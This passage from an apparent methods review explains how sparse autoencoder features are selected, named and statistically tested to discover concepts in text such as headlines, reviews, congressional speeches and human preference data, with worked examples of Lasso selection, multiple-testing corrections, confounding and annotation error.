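*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* takes the opposite approach, testing features first and naming them afterwards. A bad name then cannot cause a significant feature to be missed, but it can make the finding useless or misleading. In one experiment, people read a newspaper article either about inflation or about tourist attractions in Miami and later explained in their own words why prices had risen. The paper's strictest test found three features that differed between the groups, but none of their names met the paper's accuracy threshold. One name was about the word "a" or "an" before "result". The statistical finding still held, but it offered no insight into what people had learned from the news.

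A clear name can be a greater risk. In another experiment, some participants read an expert's account that blamed inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic. Their explanations the next day more often activated a feature named "words expressing greed, excess desire, or entitlement". The paper suggests that the expert's account had reinforced people's existing beliefs about greed. But the feature might also activate on phrases about excess or pent-up demand. If so, participants may have been repeating what they had read. Labeling which explanations blame greed and comparing the two groups would help settle the question.

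### When a wrong name predicts well

A name can describe its feature badly and still predict the target on held-out texts. Suppose the billing feature had been named "is angry at the restaurant". Angry reviews surely have lower ratings, so the hypothesis would pass, and it would be a true claim about reviews even though it came from a wrong name. But the claim that the feature detects anger would be false, and the vocabulary would lack the more specific finding about refunds.

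Names that nearly restate the target are especially likely to pass. HypoGeniC, one of the competing methods in the Yelp comparison, uses a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples. One of its hypotheses, that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", had an R-squared of 0.67, higher than that of any significant SAE hypothesis, but it adds little to the fact that unhappy customers give low ratings. Analysts who chose names by how well they predict would tend to favour ones like this, an incentive that choosing by fidelity avoids.

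Another comparison shows that names can predict well even when they fit poorly. Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE features with other numbers computed from the embeddings and kept the rest of their method the same. They tried the embeddings' raw axes, the directions of greatest variation found by principal component analysis (PCA), and the 20 hidden units of a small network trained to predict the target.

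| Source of the features | Average F1 of names | Average predictive score | Significant hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.84 | 0.72 | 45 of 60 |
| Small predictive network | 0.64 | 0.70 | 27 of 60 |
| PCA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 23 of 60 |
| Raw axes | 0.55 | 0.71 | 30 of 60 |

The predictive score averages AUC for headlines and speeches with R-squared for Yelp. It hardly differs between the rows, although the names fitted the raw axes much worse than they fitted the SAE features. The number of significant hypotheses differs far more. Movva and colleagues report that the alternatives tended to produce generic names, which can predict well together while mostly repeating one another. The features changed along with the names, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fidelity, but it does show that good overall prediction is weak evidence that the names are accurate.

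A restaurant owner who wants to know what unhappy customers complain about needs only a true hypothesis. What the feature actually detects matters when someone uses its activations to select texts. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to explain preference data, the human judgements that developers use to train language models. Suppose a feature in such data is named "flatters the user", and annotations confirm that people prefer flattering responses, but the feature actually detects exclamation marks. A developer who removed the examples with the highest activations would mostly remove examples with exclamation marks and leave much of the flattery. Selecting examples by annotations for flattery would avoid this mistake.

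## Choosing predictive features without mistaking chance or confounding for a finding

A dictionary has far more features than analysts want to name and test, so they use a statistical rule to pick the few that best predict the target. Some of the selected features will match the target by luck. Others will predict it only because they mark something else related to the target, such as a speech's topic.

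### Three selection rules

In their experiments, Movva and colleagues use the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. For a numerical target, it finds the coefficients β that minimise

(1/N) × ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ × (|β₁| + … + |β_M|),

where y holds the target values of N texts and Z their activations. The penalty makes many coefficients exactly zero, and a larger λ makes more of them zero. To get H features, a program adjusts λ by binary search until exactly H coefficients are nonzero.

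The other two rules score each feature on its own. One uses the correlation between the feature's activation and the target. The other uses a separation score, which at this stage compares the target's average on the texts that activate the feature most to the target's average on texts where the feature is inactive.

Suppose an analyst wants to choose two of the four features below to predict the ratings of 1,000 reviews. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 stars. The features are already named, and each is either on or off to keep the arithmetic simple. The two staff features are on together in 180 reviews, and the second predicts ratings only because of this overlap. All other pairs of features are uncorrelated.

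| Feature | Active reviews | Separation score | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude staff | 200 | −2.00 | −0.62 |
| Unprofessional staff | 200 | −1.75 | −0.54 |
| Long waits | 200 | −1.00 | −0.31 |
| Food poisoning | 10 | −2.30 | −0.18 |

The separation score selects "food poisoning" and "rude staff". Correlation selects "rude staff" and "unprofessional staff", which are nearly the same. The Lasso, with all features scaled to equal variance, selects "rude staff" and "long waits", because "unprofessional staff" adds nothing once "rude staff" is in the regression.

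Separation scores are noisy for rare features, including ones an owner may well want to hear about, such as food poisoning. If 1,000 features were unrelated to ratings and each was active on ten reviews, the largest score would typically be about 1.4 stars by chance. If each was active on 200 reviews, it would be about 0.35 stars.

When two features carry almost the same information, chance variation in the data can decide which one the Lasso keeps, so a feature's absence from the list is poor evidence that it doesn't matter. The Lasso also leaves some duplicates in, such as the three Yelp hypotheses about rude staff.

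### Comparing two versions of the same text

The headline data allow a cleaner comparison because the website Upworthy showed each visitor one of several headlines for the same article, chosen at random, and recorded the clicks. Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates in each test, randomly labeled them A and B, and predicted whether A had the higher rate. They trained the SAE on individual headlines but selected features using the differences in activation between the two headlines, ΔZ = Z_A − Z_B.

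Suppose both headlines mention a rescued dog, but only A promises a surprise. If the activations for "dog" and "surprise" are (0.8, 0.9) for A and (0.8, 0) for B, the difference is (0, 0.9). The dog feature cancels out, so the popularity of dog stories cannot make surprise look more effective than it is.

Because visitors saw headlines at random, a real difference in clicks must come from the headlines. But editors chose the wording, and a headline that promises a surprise may also be shorter or mention a video. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature.

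### How many findings luck can produce

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* gives the example of an experiment in which a treatment affects 100 of 10,000 features. If a researcher tests each feature at the usual 5% level and detects all 100, about 495 of the other 9,900 will also test as significant by chance. About 83% of the 595 apparent findings will be false.

Naming adds to the problem, because a researcher who already knows which features predict low ratings can keep rewording a feature's name until the name has a small p-value. Testing the name on the same texts used to write it would not reveal this.

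### Testing finished names on new texts

Movva and colleagues address both problems by testing the names only on held-out texts. For Yelp, they set aside 10,000 reviews for this test and another 10,000 for validation.

The split between training and held-out data has to keep related texts together. Upworthy used some headlines in more than one test, so splitting by test could have put the same headline in both sets. Movva and colleagues prevented this. They also kept all excerpts from a congressional speech in the same set, and the held-out set included only one excerpt per speech.

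GPT-4o-mini then annotates every held-out text for all 20 names, and a joint regression predicts the target from the annotations:

Y = b₀ + b₁Ĉ₁ + … + b₂₀Ĉ₂₀ + error,

where Ĉ₁ is 1 if the model judges that the text contains the first concept and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no target such as party, they use a logistic regression. A hypothesis is significant if its coefficient has a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

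Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests is called a Bonferroni correction. If none of the 20 concepts were associated with the target and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 64% at the 0.05 level. With the correction, it is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The divisor can be 20, even if the dictionary has 4,096 features, because the held-out texts were not used to choose the 20 concepts. Across the 60 hypotheses for headlines, reviews and speeches, chance alone should produce at most 0.15 significant results on average, and 45 were significant.

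A coefficient in a joint regression compares texts that have the same annotations for the other 19 concepts. This penalises redundant names, but it also makes some results easy to misread. "Discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant for congressional speeches, although the Republican share of speakers was only about one percentage point higher among excerpts with the concept than among those without it. The association is clear only after the regression accounts for the other concepts, so it would be misleading to say that talk of growth indicates a Republican speaker.

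The main drawback of splitting is that fewer texts remain for each step. Movva and colleagues held out nearly a third of the headline pairs to have a good chance of detecting small effects. Someone with 150 survey answers can hardly spare a third of them, and probably cannot train a useful SAE on them either.

### Testing every feature before naming any

The November 2026 draft of *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* tests every feature instead of selecting some first. It argues that choosing features by predictive power narrows the search, gives researchers another decision to exploit, and can discard features on which a treatment has a large effect. The features come from an SAE that others trained on the internal activations of a Gemma language model, so the researcher's own texts do not affect the dictionary, and a few hundred of them can be enough.

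The paper also uses a less strict criterion than a Bonferroni correction, which limits the probability of even one false finding and is stricter than many exploratory studies need. The paper limits the probability of k or more false findings to 5%. With k = 5, the researcher accepts that up to four findings may be false. The simplest procedure for an experiment has seven steps.

1. Set aside a random part of the texts, usually 10% to 20%, for scoring names.
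2. Record whether each feature is active anywhere in each text, and drop features that are never active.
3. For each feature j, average the contributions X_ij of the n remaining texts to get the estimated effect θ̂_j. If half the participants received the treatment, X_ij is 2 for a treated participant's text with the feature, −2 for an untreated participant's text with it, and 0 for any text without it. The test statistic is T_j = √n × θ̂_j/σ̂_j, where σ̂_j is the standard deviation of the contributions.
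4. Simulate data without any effects. Draw a random number ξ_i for each text from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute B_j = Σ ξ_i(X_ij − θ̂_j)/(√n × σ̂_j) for every feature. Record the k-th largest absolute value of B_j.
5. Repeat the simulation many times. The threshold c is the value that only 5% of the recorded numbers exceed.
6. Keep every feature for which |T_j| is greater than c.
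7. Have a language model name these features from texts in the main sample, and score the names on the texts set aside in step 1.

The simulation assigns each text one random number for all its features, so features that occur together also rise and fall together. The threshold can therefore be lower than a Bonferroni correction would require. Raising k lowers it further, because the program records the kth largest absolute value from each simulation. If the five largest are 4.1, 3.9, 3.7, 3.5 and 3.4, it records 4.1 for k = 1 and 3.4 for k = 5. A longer version of the procedure recalculates the threshold after the first findings and may then add more findings.

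The mathematical guarantee holds for large samples and small k. Researchers can check a particular study by assigning fake treatments at random and counting the findings, all of which must be false. In simulations based on one of the paper's datasets, the error rate exceeded its limit only with the smallest sample, 150 texts, and k = 1. Otherwise the test was stricter than necessary.

Researchers can also limit the share of findings that are false. If the procedure keeps R features, adding the q features with the next largest test statistics gives a set in which, with about 95% confidence, the false share is at most

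(k − 1 + q)/(R + q).

With k = 5 and R = 162, a researcher who tolerates 10% false findings can add 13 features. The original set could contain 4 false findings, so even if all 13 additions were false, the total would be 17 out of 175, or 9.7%. With R = 17, 4 false findings would already be 24% of the original set, so at a 10% limit the researcher must report none.

These guarantees apply to features, not to their names. For a name's accuracy on the m reserved texts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

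accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/m).

If a name has a measured accuracy of 0.80 on 35 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.93. In that case, 35 texts are too few to show that the name's true accuracy exceeds the paper's threshold of 0.75.

### Three economics studies revisited

The paper applies the procedure to data from three published studies, one of which contributed two experiments.

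| Texts | Number of texts | Features tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation after an expert account | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Explanations of inflation after a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Guesses at why someone joined a political campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Work emails written with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

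The original researchers' hand coding showed that the expert account of pent-up demand raised next-day mentions of that cause by 37.8 percentage points and lowered those of the energy crisis by 7.9 points. The new analysis found a feature for words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending" that rose by nearly as much as the hand-coded category. It found no drop in features specific to energy, but features for the war in Ukraine and for international actors became less common. The paper suggests that the account shifted attention from global to domestic causes. Mentions of energy may still have fallen, since a feature can miss the threshold when the sample is too small.

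In the news-article experiment, raising k from 1 to 5 increased the number of findings from three, all unhelpful, to 17. The 17 include features for supply and demand, economic jargon and labour shortages. The labour shortages feature had not appeared in the original analysis.

Participants in the campaign experiment saw a tweet from a supposed partner who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, either before or after reading an article on the subject. They then explained why they thought the partner had joined. The original researchers ranked phrases of up to three words and concluded that participants more often used phrases about the article or its evidence when the partner had read it before joining. With k = 1, the new analysis found much the same, including increases of 14.8 percentage points for references to the Washington Post and for the word "article". With k = 5, it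 also found features for academic credentials, up nearly 10 points, and for being persuaded by arguments, up just over 7. The original researchers had run separate experiments to establish that the article's credibility and persuasiveness mattered.

The original study reported that access to ChatGPT reduced the time spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised quality grades by 18%. In the emails, access increased phrases such as "I hope this email finds you well" and language of reassurance and collaboration, and reduced exclamation marks and informal uses of "so" and "get". These differences might explain the better grades, but the analysis did not test whether graders rewarded them. The 46 findings at k = 1 are also somewhat uncertain, because the sample is slightly smaller than the one on which the simulated error rate was too high.

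The counts in the table overstate how many distinct concepts the procedure found. Three of the email features, for instance, detect the same opening phrase.

### When a feature only marks a topic or a role

The experiments above assigned the treatment at random, so a difference in the texts that chance cannot explain is an effect of the treatment. Restaurant reviews and political speeches involve no random assignment, so a feature may predict the target because both depend on a third variable, a problem called confounding.

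The congressional speeches contain a clear case of confounding. One of the 15 significant hypotheses of Movva and colleagues is that Republican excerpts more often contain the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", and two others concern committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time, and the majority manages the schedule. These hypotheses correctly predict party, but they reflect who ran Congress more than what the parties believed. Testing on held-out speeches cannot detect the problem, because the same party ran Congress when those speeches were given.

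*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* lets researchers name the variables they want to account for, called covariates, when selecting features. Its main method compares texts only with others in the same group, or stratum. For each feature and for the target, it subtracts the average of the text's stratum:

z̃ = z − (average activation in the stratum)

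ỹ = y − (average target in the stratum).

It then runs the Lasso on these differences. Suppose 70% of 500 procedural excerpts and 45% of 500 policy excerpts are by Republicans. A feature for unanimous consent is active on 200 procedural excerpts, 140 of them by Republicans, and on no policy excerpts. Across all excerpts, its separation score is 0.70 − 0.54 = 0.16. Among procedural excerpts, Republicans account for 70% whether or not the feature is active, so the subtraction removes the association completely.

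The method also gives texts in small strata more weight, so a rare topic influences the selection as much as a common one. But it assumes that a feature's association with the target has the same direction in every stratum. If a topic is associated with one party before 2011 and the other afterwards, the two associations can cancel out.

For such cases, the paper offers a Lasso with interactions, which adds the product of each feature and each covariate as a predictor. A feature can then be selected even if it predicts the target in only one stratum. With 1,024 features and three covariates, this adds 3,072 predictors, most of which are nearly always zero. If a feature is active in 1% of 10,000 texts and a covariate independently applies to 5%, only about five texts have both.

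To test the methods, the paper divides summaries of congressional bills into two collections, A and B, with known differences. The first test is to find which subtopics within three areas of social policy distinguish A from B. Social policy makes up 50%, 35% or 20% of A, and the rest of A concerns government and the economy. B has the opposite mixture. When the shares are unequal, the broad theme itself predicts the collection and can distract from the subtopics. In the second test, the difference between A and B reverses after 2011.

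GPT-4.1 scored each resulting hypothesis 1 if it was the same as the correct answer, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was distinct. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | 50% social policy | 35% | 20% | Reversal after 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lasso | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Separation score | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Lasso within strata, reweighted | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
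| Lasso with interactions | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Names from random texts | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Names from correctly sorted texts | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

When the themes were unevenly distributed, the ordinary Lasso did about as well as naming random groups of texts. The reweighted method came close to the best score that the naming step allowed. Comparing texts within strata without reweighting scored between 0.52 and 0.53, so both parts of the method contributed. Each method failed on the problem that the other was designed for, so before choosing one, researchers need some idea of whether associations reverse. Giving a language model the covariates and sample texts directly scored only 0.06 when social policy made up 20% of A.

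The evidence from real data is more limited. The paper generated ten hypotheses with the ordinary Lasso and ten with the reweighted method for each of two collections. For the congressional speeches, the covariate was policy or procedure. For transcripts of mathematics lessons, the target was how well teachers helped students with their errors, and the covariate was how much they had to manage behaviour. Most hypotheses appeared in both lists, leaving five unique to each method across the two collections. Two experts per subject rated the helpfulness of these unique hypotheses, which averaged 3.1 out of 5 for the reweighted method and 2.5 for the ordinary Lasso. Each average covers only five hypotheses, so it could easily change with a different dataset.

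Even after adjusting for procedure, requests for unanimous consent, committee hearings and voting schedules still appeared in both lists of congressional results. This is probably because the parties also differ in which kinds of procedural speech they give, and the method removes only differences between the strata. A researcher interested only in policy would do better to drop procedural speeches.

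The researcher also has to know which covariates matter and measure them well. If one is missing, its confounding remains. Using too many leaves some strata with too few texts to compare. The final regression on held-out texts should also include the covariates. Otherwise, a procedural hypothesis that selection failed to remove could still be mistaken for a finding about party.

### What annotation errors do to p-values

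The joint regression treats the language model's annotations as exact, so its p-values account for sampling variation in the texts but not for annotation errors. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

When an analyst tests one concept at a time, annotation errors unrelated to the target shrink the separation score, as errors in the name do, but they don't create a false association. Suppose 5% of reviews contain a concept, and the annotator recognises 80% of them but also marks 2% of the others. The analyst then needs nearly twice as many texts to detect the association as with error-free annotation.

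In a joint regression, even such errors can produce false findings. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reviews mention rude staff, which lowers ratings by two stars. Slow service has no effect of its own, but half of the rude-staff reviews mention it, as do 1,500 others. If the annotator misses a quarter of the rude-staff reviews, the regression can't fully adjust for rudeness. Among reviews marked as free of rudeness, 7.7% of those that mention slow service describe rude staff, compared with 1.6% of the rest. Slow service therefore appears to lower ratings by about 0.1 stars. If ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the p-value for slow service is about 0.0006, well below the Bonferroni threshold. Errors in measuring a covariate weaken the adjustment for confounding in the same way.

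Errors that depend on the target are worse. The annotator doesn't see the rating, but an angry tone in the text may influence its judgement. Suppose 2% of reviews mention parking, whatever their rating, and the annotator finds them all. Among the reviews that don't mention parking, it wrongly marks 3% of those with low ratings and 1% of those with high ratings. With 5,000 reviews in each group, parking would falsely appear to predict low ratings with a p-value below one in a million, and adding more reviews would lower the p-value further.

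Agreement between two models is limited evidence that their judgements are correct. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* reports that its annotator, an open Qwen model, agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 95.3% of 600 judgements. But the same angry tone can mislead two models, and high agreement is easy to reach when most texts lack the concept.

A better remedy is to have people label a random sample of the held-out texts and use their labels to correct the rest:

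corrected share = share marked by the model + average of (human label − model's annotation) in the sample.

In the parking example, the model marks 4.9% of low-rated reviews, and correcting this figure with the human labels would lower it to about 2%. The correction is right on average if the human labels are right, but it adds uncertainty. With 500 labelled reviews in the low-rated group, the margin of error is roughly 1.5 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference, one of several recent methods cited in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, extends this correction to regressions and other estimates.

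Testing features directly prevents annotation errors from affecting the p-values, so those errors affect only the accuracy scores of the names. Someone still has to check the texts to support a claim about what people wrote, rather than about a feature such as 1174.

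## Whether the method finds concepts nobody proposed

Analysts use an SAE instead of asking experts or a language model for concepts mainly because it may find some that neither would suggest. Tests on held-out texts show whether the listed concepts predict the target, but not how many good concepts are missing from the list.

Let U be the set of concepts that are associated with the target and that nobody had proposed before the analysis, and let F be the set of concepts that the method returns. The method's recall of unanticipated concepts is

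recall = |F ∩ U| / |U|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of concepts in a set. (The recall used to measure fidelity counts texts, while this one counts concepts.) If U has 40 concepts and the method returns ten of them, recall is 0.25.

The analyst can check the ten but rarely knows about the 40. Counting them would require a complete list of the concepts to be found, which hardly anyone has for real texts. The count also depends on how finely concepts are divided, since rude waiters and rude managers could be one concept or two. Whether anybody had already proposed a concept depends on whom one asks, since a waiter would already know much of what surprises a statistician about restaurant reviews.

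Some researchers instead hide known concepts in a collection and check whether a method recovers them. Others count the findings that predict a real outcome and check whether these add anything to earlier work.

### Recovering hidden topics

Movva and colleagues tested whether methods could recover hidden topics from two collections that people had already sorted by topic. One has about 12,000 Wikipedia articles in 69 narrow categories. The target is 1 if an article belongs to any of the five most common categories and 0 otherwise. A method receives the articles and targets but not the categories, and must return five hypotheses about what the positive articles cover. A harder version hides 15 categories. The other collection has about 21,000 congressional bills, with five hidden topics out of 70.

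Three other methods were run on the same tasks. BERTopic groups texts with similar embeddings into topics. A Lasso then picks the topics that best predict the target, and a language model names them. NLParam trains a small network to predict the target and uses a language model to describe its hidden units. It keeps a description only if annotating the training texts with it improves the prediction. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples, then to generate new ones from the examples that the first hypotheses mispredicted.

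GPT-4o-mini annotated 2,000 held-out texts for each hypothesis, and a program paired hypotheses with hidden topics to make them agree as closely as possible. The first number in each cell is the average F1 between the annotations and the true topics. The second is a similarity score based on GPT-4o's rating of each pair as the same (1), related (0.5) or distinct (0).

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
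|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

The SAE method beat NLParam and HypoGeniC by a wide margin and BERTopic by a smaller one. On the bills, the SAE method and BERTopic had nearly the same F1, and BERTopic's names were closer to the hidden topics. On the five Wikipedia topics, BERTopic missed the one about battles and returned redundant hypotheses about state highways.

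All five of the SAE method's Wikipedia hypotheses were at least related to a hidden topic. "Is about episodes of The Simpsons television show" had an F1 of 0.92. "Is about a New York State Route" was close but too narrow, since the hidden topic was roads in the whole northeastern United States. Its F1 was 0.71. If every article that fits this hypothesis belongs to the topic, the hypothesis covers about 55% of the topic's articles.

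The similarity score can miss larger errors. GPT-4o rated "is about hurricanes or tropical storms" as the same as the hidden topic, Atlantic tropical cyclones, yet the F1 was only 0.52. If the name covers every article on the topic, that F1 means only about a third of the articles that fit the name belong to the topic.

These results show that the method can recover concepts it wasn't given. But Wikipedia's editors had already thought of all of them, and anyone who skimmed the positive articles would soon propose a concept like The Simpsons. The hidden concepts are also all topics, which are easier to recover because texts on the same topic have similar embeddings. Recall could be much lower for concepts such as sarcasm or the absence of an apology.

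### Recovering rare combinations

Jiang and colleagues mixed ten artificial texts into 990 others. This is a better test of whether the method finds unexpected concepts, because the artificial texts have odd combinations of traits. Some are in Croatian with many emojis, some explain the rules of baseball in slang, and some express conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The features came from the tokens of a language model rather than from text embeddings.

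To find such combinations, Jiang and colleagues compute the normalised pointwise mutual information of every pair of features,

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j)),

where p(i) is the share of texts on which feature i is active and p(i, j) the share on which both are. It is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that are always active together. If two features are each active on ten of 1,000 texts and share eight of them, the NPMI is ln(80)/4.83 = 0.91. Many pairs score highly for a dull reason, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose names have dissimilar embeddings.

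The pairs that remained included the planted combinations. A language model that read the same 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found the combinations only some of the time. Its answers changed when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the texts, even at a temperature of 0.

But Jiang and colleagues knew which pairs to look for. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about two billion pairs, and two features that are active only on the same single text have an NPMI of 1. Someone who didn't know about the Croatian emojis would have to pick them out of the other surviving pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reader would have noticed the combination, only that it was on the list.

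They also looked for pairs of correlated concepts in real texts and checked the pairs by having a language model annotate the texts. The annotations supported the SAE's pairs better than those proposed by a language model or a topic model. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language often occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, features for questions and answers occurred with features for software, because the Pile includes many pages from the programming site Stack Exchange. This second correlation is real but already well known to people who work with the Pile.

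### Findings about real outcomes

For headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches, nobody has a list of correct answers. Movva and colleagues had each method propose 20 hypotheses per collection and counted those that were significant in a joint regression on held-out texts. The numbers in brackets show how well all 20 together predict the target, measured by AUC for headlines and speeches and by R-squared for reviews. Times and costs are for the speeches, with costs based on OpenAI's prices in January 2025.

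| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 | 18 min | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 of 60 | 905 min | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 of 60 | 3 min | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 of 60 | 575 min | $11.02 |

The SAE method produced the largest number of significant hypotheses in every collection. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but its most predictive hypotheses nearly restate the rating. The SAE hypotheses about food poisoning and dishonest business practices are more informative to an owner.

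Costs differ so much because NLParam and HypoGeniC have a language model annotate the training texts for every hypothesis they consider. Movva and colleagues estimate that running either on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would take more than 78 hours and cost more than $500, so they limited both to 20,000 training texts. An SAE computes all its features for a text at once, without a language model, which makes it practical to consider 1,024 candidate concepts, including ones that seem unpromising. At the earlier price of about $3.50 for 40,000 annotations, having a language model annotate 200,000 reviews for that many concepts would cost about $18,000.

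The number of significant hypotheses doesn't measure recall by itself, because recall also depends on how many there were to find. On the speeches, asking for 100 hypotheses yielded 33 significant ones, so the first 15 were less than half of the number the same dictionary could produce.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the findings add to earlier research. An earlier study of the speeches had listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker's party. Counts of these phrases alone predict party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 hypotheses raises it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 remain significant after controlling for the phrases. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues used five hypotheses that other researchers had generated with a language model and validated with human annotators as the comparison. Those five have an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 SAE hypotheses raises it to 0.70.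 All 15 remain significant.

A hypothesis can pass this test without being new to anyone. It was well known in 2005 that Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy, but annotating texts for this criticism still improves the prediction because a list of phrases measures it badly. The results on headlines are more informative because few people have firm expectations about what makes a headline work. The largest effect was for headlines that mention photographs or other images, and headlines about environmental issues went with fewer clicks. None of the other methods produced a significant hypothesis about either topic. They did share some of the other findings. NLParam found that surprise attracts clicks, and both NLParam and HypoGeniC found that rhetorical questions reduce them.

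Three computational social scientists who had not worked on the study rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. They counted a hypothesis as helpful if it helped them understand the target and was worth exploring further, and they also judged whether it was clear enough to apply to new texts. By majority vote, 24 of the SAE method's 30 hypotheses were helpful, 29 were clear enough, and 23 were both. BERTopic, the next best method, had seven that were both. Nobody asked the raters whether they had already thought of the hypotheses, which would have tested discovery more directly.

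Much of the method's success comes from the SAE itself. In the earlier comparison, raw embedding axes, principal components and a small predictive network predicted the targets about as well as the SAE, but none produced more than 30 significant hypotheses. The SAE divided much the same information into more distinct concepts that a language model could name.

### Preference data

In preference data, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers can measure whether people prefer long or polite responses, but only if they think to check. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues searched seven such datasets for preferences without a prior list of which ones to look for.

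For the headlines, Movva and colleagues had trained an SAE on single texts and then subtracted activations. Here they subtract the embeddings of the two responses first,

e_Δ = e_A − e_B,

and train the SAE on the differences. Each feature then represents a way in which responses to the same prompt differ. Its activation is positive if response A has more of the property and negative if B does. The dictionaries are small, with 32 features, of which four are active on an average pair. GPT-5 names each feature from five pairs, and Movva and colleagues drop features whose activations don't correlate significantly with annotations based on the name. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

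The features are useful even before anyone looks at the votes, because a dataset can reveal preferences only about things on which its responses differ. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content.

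The table shows some of the preferences people expressed. LMArena is a website where the public compares chatbots, HH-RLHF is an early dataset from Anthropic, and the Reddit data consist of comments compared by their votes.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
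| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The result for sustainability is probably the best example of a concept that nobody would have proposed. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the annotators apparently disliked the digression. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these votes might still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

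In the LMArena pairs that most strongly activate the refusal feature, one response usually refuses a harmful request properly and the other complies, and users usually chose the one that complies. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model, which scores responses during chatbot training, on the corrected data. Reversing the votes raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly. Movva and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected model.

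Refusals are an easy concept to anticipate, and earlier research had already found that training on LMArena votes makes models less safe. The SAE's contribution was to identify which examples were responsible. Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles from individual pairs, missed this problem, as well as the preference for Markdown formatting and the dislike of sustainability.

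Each method contributed ten features for each of five datasets. Of the 50 SAE features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly with specifics. They did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where eight principles but only four SAE features remained significant when both sets were included in one regression.

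One check in the study comes closer to measuring recall. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they preferred a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active on the same pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. When the comparison used four random inactive features instead, 33.3% matched. If a third of all explanations would match something by chance, the features captured a real reason in about 41% of cases, since (0.604 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.41. People often misjudge their own reasons, so some explanations may have failed to match because they were inaccurate, not because the SAE missed the real reason.

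The SAE features also did better than simpler features on the preference data. On average, 18 of the 32 SAE features had names that were accurate and distinct from one another, compared with 10.7 for the embedding axes with the most variation and 4.6 for principal components.

### Comparing models and sorting documents

The same approach can compare two collections of texts, such as the outputs of different language models. Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of responses in each collection on which each feature is active. They rename the features whose shares differ most, then have a language model summarise them as at most ten hypotheses. A second language model checks every response for the property each hypothesis describes.

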